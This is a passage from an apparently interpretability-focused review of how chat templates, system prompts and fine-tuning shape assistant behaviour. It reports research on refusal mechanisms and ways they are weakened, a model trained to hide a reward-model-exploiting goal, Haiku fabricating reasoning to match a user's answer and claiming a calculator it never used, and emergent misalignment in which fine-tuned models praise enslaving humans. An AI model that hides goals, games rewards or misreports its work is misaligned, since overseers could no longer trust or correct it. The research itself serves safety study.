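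Maczan's results suggest how much the format could matter. Some of the prompts were deliberately unusual, such as one from an alien who has never heard of software. On these prompts, the base models scored 0.37 for self-reference on a scale from 0 to 2, while the chat models scored 0.61 on plain text and 1.58 with the chat template. The template accounted for about 80% of the increase from 0.37 to 1.58. If it had a similar effect on philosophical language, most of the apparent effect of post-training on Qwen would come from the format.

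B₁ is uninformative for a model like Qwen3-1.7B-Base, because the rate of disclaimers in gibberish doesn't measure how often the model would add them to coherent answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suggest giving the base model a few sample exchanges in a matching format, but they didn't run this test. Anyone running it would need to choose the samples carefully, since a polite example could itself make the model more likely to refuse or disclaim. They would also have to test the chat model with the same samples in plain text, in addition to its usual template.

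Researchers could run the full experiment on some base models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* inserted first-person reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents and put a special assistant marker before each one. Post-training used the same marker, so the base model had learned what kind of text follows it before post-training began.

### When a prompt becomes part of the weights

Developers can train a prompt's effects into a model's weights, so researchers cannot always separate the effects of format from those of the weights. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) describes how Meta did this with Llama 2-Chat. Meta had the model write safe answers with a safety prompt in its input, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the prompt removed. A researcher who tests Llama 2-Chat without a system prompt is therefore still measuring some of the safety prompt's effect,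 but will attribute it to the weights.

Software can also add a prompt without the researcher noticing. The tokenizers for two MPT chat models insert a default safety prompt unless the user supplies another system prompt. Researchers need to check the exact tokens that reach the model before describing a condition as having no system prompt.

The effect of fine-tuning on safety can also depend on whether the prompts used in training and testing match. In experiments on Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Lyu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks damaged safety less when they left the safety prompt out during training and restored it for testing.

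### Refusal and the start of a reply

The chat template's markers between the user's request and the reply can gather information from the whole request. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six chat models rely on these markers when refusing requests.

The first experiment compared attention on harmful and harmless requests. At the last position before the reply, attention tended to shift from the request towards the chat template's markers when the request was harmful. In one Llama 3 head, for example, it moved from a noun in the request to the label "assistant".

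They then used a form of activation patching. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced the information its heads could read from one region, either the words of the request or the markers, with information from a harmless request. Patching the markers in a small number of important heads moved the model substantially towards complying, while patching the request generally had much less effect. They measured this with a probe on the model's final activations rather than by reading full replies.

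Leong and colleagues conclude that these models' decisions about safety are anchored in the template. But chat models may use the template positions for many other decisions, such as which language to reply in. Repeating the patching on one of those decisions would show whether refusal is unusual in this respect.

Either way, the result may help explain why the refusal direction from Llama's base model worked so poorly in Meta's chat model, since that direction came from plain text without the chat template's markers. Testing a chat model's refusals on plain text also leaves out the markers, so it may bypass part of the mechanism that operates in the product.

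An earlier study looked at the first words of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions. They had both versions of each model read the same harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at every token:

D = Σ p_chat(t) · log[p_chat(t) / p_base(t)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t, and D is zero when the two models make identical predictions. D was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so post-training mostly changed how replies begin.

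They also had the base models continue replies that began with a short refusal, such as "I am unable". Depending on the wording, the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. The base models could already continue a refusal but seldom started one. A finding about how a base model continues a refusal might therefore apply to its chat version, but it would not explain why the chat model starts to refuse.

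These are old models, and the pattern depends on training. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that started with a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal, its predictions also changed at later tokens.

### Claude as a preschooler

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2025) includes a small example of what a system prompt changes inside a model. The prompt told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and should answer directly. When the researchers asked for the square root of 27, the model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. With no system prompt, or with one that described a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

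The researchers traced the features that contributed to the preschooler's answer:

1. "Preschool student" activates features for preschool-age children, although the prompt doesn't mention a child or an age.
2. These lead to features for role-playing as a child.
3. Role-playing as a child strengthens the features for "I don't know".

A feature for hard problems also affects the last step. It is also active for the graduate student, who answers anyway, so difficulty alone doesn't make the model say it doesn't know. The feature is inactive for the square root of 25, and the preschooler answers. When the researchers activated it artificially, the preschooler became more likely to decline to answer.

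They also tested the first preschool feature on its own by strengthening it in the default assistant. When asked its age, the model said it was five, whereas it would normally have said it was an AI made by Anthropic.

The system prompt seems to have worked by activating features the model already had. Those features may well come from pretraining, which includes plenty of text about children, but the researchers didn't look for them in the base model. Even if they are there, nobody could predict from a base-model study that this assistant would withhold an answer it could give, because that depends on the system prompt. An evaluator who tested the model only in the preschooler role would also underestimate its mathematical ability.

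Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The work covers one short system prompt and essentially one question, so it shows one way a system prompt can work, but other prompts may work differently.

### Plain-text tests and long sessions

Researchers should not treat results from a chat model tested only with document-style prompts as evidence about the assistant. Without the chat template, Maczan's models disclaimed 36% of the time instead of 53%, and used the experiential voice 15 times as often. Plain text is still useful for comparing the chat model with its base model, but researchers should then repeat the test with the template and the product's system prompt, which takes little extra work once they have the prompts.

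Results from short tests with the template also can't be assumed to apply to long sessions with tools. Maczan's models answered single prompts in at most 500 tokens, and the preschooler answered one question. A coding assistant may read thousands of lines of files, web pages and error messages before its next action. The template surrounds all this text, but most of it looks like the documents base models learn from.

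The template's influence might weaken as such text accumulates, and the assistant's character can also drift over a conversation. Or the template might keep its influence because its markers reappear just before every reply. Researchers could test this by asking Maczan's questions at the start of a session and again after 20 and 100 rounds of tool use. They could also patch the markers before each reply, as Leong and colleagues did, to see whether the model still relies on them. If the results stayed the same, developers would have some reason to apply findings from short tests to long sessions, at least for the behaviours they had tested.

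## Circuit tracing inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

The preschooler study built on circuit tracing, a method that Anthropic published in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how the method works, and the other paper, by Lindsey and colleagues, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

These case studies examine an assistant's own weights, so nobody has to extrapolate from a base model. Lindsey and colleagues don't report tracing their prompts in Haiku's base version, so judging how much a study of the base model would have found depends on indirect evidence, such as the form of the prompt, the kind of text that activates a feature, and later studies of open models.

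### How the method works

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, circuit tracing imitates the MLP layers with more readable parts:

1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of all the MLP layers from a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.
2. They correct the imitation for one prompt. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, they add the difference back as an "error node". They also hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the real model. The corrected imitation then gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt.
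3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. This gives an attribution graph, with features as nodes and contributions as edges.
4. They remove the least influential nodes, which typically shrinks the graph tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour it explains. They then group features with related meanings by hand.
5. They inhibit or activate these groups in the real model, and check whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

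At layer 3, for example, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here aᵢ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer i, and the matrix Dᵢ₃ determines what they write to layer 3. Training lowers the squared error of these estimates plus a penalty for active features. In the graph, the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge = a_s · w_st

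where a_s is the strength of the source and w_st is the weight of all the direct routes between the two. With attention fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its total input.

Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the error nodes represent a substantial part of the computation. Anthropic trained the transcoder on a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data, which matters for the findings on refusal.

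The fifth step provides most of the evidence, because the graph describes the imitation, and Haiku itself could reach the same answer in another way. Some predictions in this step are still almost certain to succeed. If one feature writes in a direction that another reads, inhibiting the first will weaken the second when attention is held fixed. Effects further along the chain are more informative, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to effects on the model's answer.

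Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method across 20 prompts. The influence that the graphs assigned to one feature over another correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. But when they disturbed the imitation and the original model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later and diverged increasingly after that. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of influence than for long ones.

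### From Dallas to Austin

Completing the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, unless the model has memorised a similar sentence. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. Both groups then promote "Austin".

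Lindsey and colleagues first inhibited one group of features at a time. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model gave the capital of another state. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

The researchers then traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found a group of California features in the same position as the Texas group. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced this answer, so the test is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

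The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that the model uses a shortcut alongside the two steps. The shortcut is less certain, because a cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step connections. The post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this on a small logical model whose workings were already known. The penalty on active features can encourage such rewriting, since a feature that writes directly to late layers can avoid the penalty for the features in between. The post also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

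Ameisen and colleagues describe the same risk. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder placed them all in the first layer. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin could therefore be an artefact. This criticism does not apply to the Texas step, because the researchers ran the swap test in Haiku itself.

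### What the base model would probably have shown

The form of the Dallas prompt suits a base model, and pretraining text contains plenty of geography, so Haiku's base model probably completes it in much the same way. The same reasoning applies to a prompt asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the parts of the circuit shared between languages, 20 were active in all three versions. The researchers also used an English prompt to find features for synonyms. When they replaced the features for opposites with these, Haiku gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used.

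To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the size of the sum along one route and finds its last digit along another, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It then combines "about 92" with "ends in 5" to get 95. Anthropic has a partial control for arithmetic, because Ameisen and colleagues also traced a small 18-layer research model that had only been through pretraining. They found similar but less precise features in it. The small model got 98.6% of two-digit sums right, compared with 100% for Haiku.

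When a user asked Haiku how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. So for this skill, the small pretrained model is a better guide to how the assistant works than the assistant's own explanation.

A medical example is harder to classify because it used the chat format. The user described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for pre-eclampsia became active although the prompt didn't name the condition, and Haiku suggested visual disturbances. When researchers inhibited these features, Haiku instead suggested decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented as possible. Medical textbooks link these symptoms to pre-eclampsia, so a base model may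 well use the same features. But an association between a disease and its symptoms doesn't show how often the assistant gives sound advice.

### Planning a rhyme

Of the findings that a base model would probably share, planning in poetry is the most surprising, because predicting one token at a time doesn't seem to require planning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

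When the researchers inhibited the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead, and the earlier words changed so that they led naturally to it. In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at this point, and Haiku ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack some of the features.

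In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) later ran the experiment on 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, including base and chat versions. Instead of transcoders, they used a steering vector, which is the difference between a model's average activations on first lines with one rhyme and its average activations on first lines with another. They added the vector at a single token near the end of the first line and let the model write the second.

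Steering models towards a new rhyme worked about as well as their normal rhyming, except in some of the weakest rhymers, including the base version of Gemma 3 1B. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. For example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards words such as "night". Chat models rhymed better than their base versions, so post-training seems to improve the skill rather than create it.

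To check whether models use the whole second line to lead up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had each model complete what was left. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. This is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because a line about stars is likely to end in "night" or "light" whether or not the model planned the rhyme.

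Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used stricter criteria and found less planning in the chat versions of Qwen3. They counted a model as planning only if it had a feature for the planned word that caused it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. In one simple task, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the word after it should be "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. When the researchers removed that model's features for the planned noun, it did worse.

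On couplets, Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom shaped the line around it. The two studies overlap on Qwen3 and differ mainly in what they count as planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes positions where a probe can read the coming rhyme from positions where replacing the activation changes that rhyme. There is good evidence that base models choose a rhyme early, but it is less clear that they write towards a particular word as Haiku does. A researcher looking for this planning in a very small base model would probably miss it.

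### When Haiku doesn't know the answer

The case of an unknown athlete shows more clearly what post-training adds. Without the chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the first version as Haiku operating as a base model, which is misleading because the weights were still those of the chat model. A true base model would probably guess too, but this comparison shows only the effect of the format.

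The circuit behind the apology has three parts:

1. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. They too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.
3. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress both groups.

If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, the third part overrides the default and Haiku answers "Basketball". The researchers tested this by activating the known-answer features while Haiku processed the question about Batkin, which made it name a sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited these features for the question about Jordan, Haiku's answer sometimes suggested uncertainty.

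Under the proposed circuit, activating the features for unfamiliar names should have made Haiku decline to answer the question about Jordan, but it did not. Most of the interventions that did work needed activations much stronger than those on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

Still, the circuit helps to explain an error. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and this seems to have led Haiku to answer without knowing his papers. Inhibiting these features strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. When a user asked about a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the features were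 inactive and Haiku replied that it could not name one.

A base-model study could have found part of this circuit. The 18-layer pretrained model uses two routes to complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One runs from the word "sport" to sports in general, and the other from Jordan's name to basketball. Haiku has both routes, so someone who had traced only the small model would have correctly explained how the assistant knows the answer. But they would have had no reason to expect the assistant's default tendency not to answer, which comes from the chat format. That tendency matters more than the two routes for a claim that the assistant avoids making things up.

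### From kinds of harm to harmful requests

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division in refusals. They asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, and it refused because mixing the two produces toxic chloramine gas. Haiku would advertise either product on its own, so the refusal depends on an inference and not on either word alone.

The researchers also estimated the connections between features across many texts, rather than for a single prompt. One group of features responds to particular kinds of harm, such as hidden "backdoors" in software, mostly in text like that used for pretraining. These features feed into a second group that responds to many kinds of harmful request, mostly when a user makes one in a chat, and that activates refusal features. The researchers suggest that the model learns many separate concepts of harm during pretraining, and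 that fine-tuning connects these to a general concept of a harmful request.

This would explain why base models recognise harm even where, as in the Llama pair, the base model's refusal direction does little in the chat model. But the evidence for the connections depends on a correction that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. Many features have large weights between them but never activate on the same text, so the researchers multiply the weight V by a measure of how strongly they activate together:

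adjusted weight = V · (average of a_s · a_t) / (average of a_t)

The second factor is the source feature's average strength, counting text most heavily where the target feature is strongest. This can greatly change the ranking, since a connection with a weight of 0.02 and an average source strength of 10 scores 0.2, while one with a weight of 1 and an average strength of 0.01 scores 0.01. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small weights received high adjusted values, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the result depends on the dataset used to measure joint activity. Chats about software backdoors will activate both the backdoor features and the harmful-request features, so a high score partly reflects the researchers' choice of texts.

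The researchers also checked 200 harmful prompts from a public dataset. They found several dozen features that consistently influenced Haiku's refusals, and many of these were strongly connected to one another. This supports the claim that the circuit exists, but it can't show when the connections formed.

Lindsey and colleagues also report that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. This fits their account, but a dictionary learns features that help describe its own training text, so these dictionaries may have omitted refusals because few web pages contain them. The finding is a good reason to include chats when training a dictionary for a safety audit, but it doesn't show that the base model lacked refusal features. Anthropic could test whether the base model had them by training a dictionary on it with the same mixture of text used for Haiku.

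### Working backwards from a user's answer

Haiku can also construct its reasoning to fit what a user has said, which is close to agreeing with false statements. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4.

Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. In the attribution graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's suggested answer, 4, by 5. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made Haiku less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one.

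For comparison, the researchers used a problem that required the square root of 0.64. Haiku actually took the square root of 64 and got 8, whatever answer the user had suggested. In a third case, Haiku was given the cosine problem without a suggested answer and wrote that it had used a calculator. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, though the researchers concede that their method could have missed one.

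The graph does not show why Haiku relied on the user's answer. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features for sycophancy or for using hints play a part. These features would work by changing what the model attends to, which the graph cannot show because the method holds attention fixed. Chen and colleagues found their opinion heads in the attention computation, and most of those heads also matter in Llama's base model, so a base-model study could probably find some of what the graph misses.

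A study of a base model might also find the division by 5, since worked solutions in its training text usually reach the answer stated in advance. Such a study couldn't establish how often the assistant does this with real users. Lindsey and colleagues don't establish this either, since they chose these prompts expecting roughly this result.

### A model trained to hide a goal

In the cases so far, researchers had to guess what post-training had contributed. Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others at Anthropic had trained a model in which they knew the answer, because they had given it a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit flaws in reward models. As Lindsey and colleagues describe it, the training had three parts:

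1. The model's pretraining-style text included fictional documents about an Oxford study of reward models. According to these documents, reward models gave high scores for certain odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes.
2. In supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to show some of these habits. They included adding chocolate and urging users to vote, but not two others, adding a rhyming verse about the poem it had just written and telling users to call 9-1-1.
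3. During fine-tuning, they also penalised the model for mentioning the flaws, so it would keep its motive secret when asked.

The model began to show habits that appeared in the documents but that it had never practised, and to exploit new flaws when a prompt described them. It had therefore learned a general tendency to seek high scores from reward models, rather than a set of separate habits.

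Lindsey and colleagues then trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using only pretraining data, which included the fictional documents but no chats. In such data, one feature responded almost exclusively to discussions of the flaws or the fictional study. Yet when the researchers put 100 short, mostly unrelated questions and statements into the chat format, the feature was active on all of them. Without the format, it was active on one, a request for a poem about Paris. Five related features were each active on 19 to 100 of the formatted prompts, but at most three of the unformatted ones.

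The goal had become part of how the model represented its Assistant character. In the attribution graphs, the chat format activates the features for reward-model flaws, and these features combine with the topic to produce a particular habit. Inhibiting the features greatly reduced three of the habits.

| Habit | Trained directly? | Normal rate | Rate with the features inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
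| Adding a verse about the poem | No | 48% | 12% |
| Telling the user to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |

The mechanism was different when a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup and the model answered "Chocolate". That answer came mostly from ordinary cooking features that fine-tuning had connected directly to the word. The features for reward-model flaws contributed only weakly, although strongly inhibiting them still changed the answer to "vegetables". A habit that training rewards often enough may therefore become partly independent of the goal it serves, so developers who removed the goal would still have to check for the habit.

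A study of this model before fine-tuning could have found the right feature and still missed the danger. After training on the fictional documents, the model would presumably have represented the flaws as a topic, much as it represents geography. That would not have indicated that the model was going to exploit them. Lindsey and colleagues think fine-tuning linked the feature to the Assistant, which is likely but not certain. If the documents discussed AI assistants at length, the chat format might have activated the feature even before fine-tuning. The researchers could check by running the same 200 prompts on a checkpoint from just before fine-tuning.

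The result is encouraging for auditors because a transcoder never trained on chats still revealed something important about the assistant. But this goal was unusually easy to find, since the pretraining data described it explicitly and the researchers already knew what it was. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the method would find a subtler goal that the pretraining data didn't explicitly describe. Other methods may also work better. On *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of implanted behaviour, AI investigators did best with tools that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

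### How much weight the case studies can bear

Anthropic chose these cases because the method worked on them, and the three quarters of prompts that gave no satisfying insight were probably not a random sample. The method is least useful when the answer depends mainly on attention, as in multiple-choice questions. When Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the "B" in the prompt but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Circuit tracing would therefore explain little about the multiple-choice questions that Chen and colleagues used to study sycophancy.

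Unusual inputs cause tracing to fail in another way. Haiku refused one request for malware in which the user had scrambled the spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no interpretation, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. People who want to misuse an assistant often write in unusual ways, so auditors are especially likely to run into this problem.

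Finding nothing with circuit tracing is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an assistant has some dangerous mechanism, and that tracing would reveal it a quarter of the time. If auditors find nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that a failure to find problems should change our view of a model's safety only very modestly.

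The positive findings deserve more confidence, particularly where an intervention changed Haiku's answer as predicted. The main reservation is that the interventions often had to be very strong. If the circuit were complete, setting features to zero should have been enough to change an answer, but the researchers often had to push them to a negative multiple of their original value. Getting Haiku to give a synonym instead of an opposite took about six times the normal activation. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so they have to push harder to compensate. That is plausible, but we still don't know how much each feature matters in normal use.

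Outsiders can't trace Haiku, so they have had to test the method and its general conclusions on open models. Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, and Hanna and Ameisen used the open-source library *circuit-tracer* to study Qwen3. The computing time required limits this work. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one high-end H100 processor takes about 210 hours for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

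Outsiders could now run the comparison that the Haiku studies lack, since transcoders exist for both the base and chat versions of Gemma 3. They could ask both versions about Michael Batkin, with and without the chat template, and check whether the base model has features for unfamiliar names and whether anything connects those features to declining to answer. If the base model had the features but not the connection, that would support Anthropic's account of what post-training adds, at least in Gemma.

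## Character traits: pretraining features that change the assistant's behaviour

Anthropic's researchers could trace their model's hidden goal partly because they had put it there. Other studies began with a trait that nobody had deliberately added and traced it to features that seem to come from pretraining. These studies are some of the best evidence that a base model already contains features that can lead to an assistant's bad behaviour. But the researchers still had to use the chat model to find out which trait mattered.

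### Bad advice and GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model became malicious in other conversations, and argued for enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, as we would expect if the model was learning something about the code's author.

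Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by training a model on bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time and then asked it 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

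A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the bad advice did more than weaken trained refusals. The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when reinforcement learning rewarded incorrect answers. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so the researchers suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had. In its reasoning, o3-mini sometimes described itself as playing a "bad boy" character.

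### The toxic persona feature

To find such a representation, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's base model, using pretraining text. They then applied it to the chat model:

1. They ran the chat model on the 44 questions before and after harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
2. They added each feature to the original chat model's activations and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of replies incoherent.
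3. They subtracted these features in the misaligned models and checked whether misalignment fell.
4. They read the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

The strongest feature, which the researchers called "toxic persona", responds to quotations from immoral characters, such as German airmen joking about the mansions they had fired on in the Second World War. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), especially those that give the assistant a lawless character. Adding the feature made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its average activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models in the main comparison.

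The researchers also tested why fine-tuning would activate this feature. When they added it to the original chat model, the model got better at predicting the incorrect answers in every advice dataset and worse at predicting the correct answers in almost every one. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore easily lower the training loss by activating the feature, which also brings out the character's other traits.

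The toxic persona explains only part of the behaviour. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated these more and gave more absurd answers, while those trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of behaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

The toxic persona feature sometimes gave an earlier warning than the 44 questions. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible at about 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model also scored zero on the 44 questions, but other tests found it more deceptive.

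However, the feature was barely active in models fine-tuned on human-written answers. Some of these models gave misaligned replies as they became incoherent, and a developer who monitored only this feature would have missed those replies.

### Repeating the search in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open chat models. They fine-tuned each on harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a version trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes caused by the subject alone. The models trained on harmful advice had misalignment rates of 17 to 35%, while those trained on good advice never exceeded 0.42%.

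For each field, they took the 200 features whose activation had risen most. They then read the labels and picked about 30 candidates per model, for things such as manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreaks. About a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment when added to the aligned model. As a control, they steered each model with 50 random features from the same pool.

| Chat model | Highest misalignment rate after fine-tuning | Average rate when steering with chosen features | Average rate when steering with random features |
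|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7% | 3.28% | 0.20% |

This control partly answers the objection that researchers find persona features only because they look for features with suggestive labels. If many features with dull labels could also cause misalignment, the random sample should have included some of them. But the control tested features one at a time, so it can't rule out that features with dull labels cause misalignment in combination. It also can't detect anything the SAE failed to learn.

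A large steering effect is weak evidence of how much a feature contributes to a model's ordinary behaviour. In these results, how much a feature rose during fine-tuning didn't predict how much misalignment it caused when added. Subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also failed to reverse it across all three fields. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a single jailbreak feature raised the misalignment rate to 62%, although fine-tuning had never raised it above 35%.

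The GPT-4o experiments subtracted a large multiple of the toxic persona feature, which could push the model towards unusually good behaviour without showing what had made it bad. A better test would return the feature to its level before fine-tuning and change nothing else. When researchers ran a similar test on toxic neurons after preference training, those neurons accounted for less than a quarter of the training's effect.

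Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, using a public collection because the models' real pretraining data are not public. They found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did, so the format or the machine-written phrasing must matter as well as the subject.

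Stories may have more influence during pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to pretraining data made the resulting assistant behave worse. The difference could also be because those texts were specifically about AIs. Either way, finding the text that a feature came from doesn't tell a developer whether the feature will affect the assistant's behaviour.

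### Looking before the harmful training

The studies above chose their features after seeing the misaligned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identified features beforehand, using the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same reply after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to find a small group of directions, or subspace, for each of four fields. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones.

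Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the model's activations throughout harmful fine-tuning. The share of misaligned replies fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its replies misaligned. This is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning uses a structure already in the chat model.

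Nadaf's result doesn't show that the structure came from pretraining, since Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been through post-training, and Nadaf leaves the structure's origin open. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked learning altogether rather than just the spread to other subjects. In a separate experiment, the original contrast between insecure and educational code did not replicate. Models trained on the educational version gave misaligned replies 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for the insecure version. This weakens the idea that the implied intent behind the code explains the contrast, at least for this model.

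Besides moving the Assistant towards a bad character, fine-tuning might damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to separate these effects. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to keep its original questionnaire answers when playing other characters. If the Assistant still became harmful, a shift between intact characters would be enough to explain emergent misalignment. If it didn't, features that describe characters in the original model might be a poor guide to the damaged one.

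### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find a trait without training an SAE. They start from a description of the trait in words, and they found directions for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to hallucinate, which they call persona vectors. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, adapted the method to 240 traits:

1. A language model writes five pairs of opposite system prompts for each trait. For impoliteness, one prompt demands harsh replies and the other polite ones.
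2. The chat model answers the same questions under both prompts, and a judge model scores each reply for the trait from 0 to 100.
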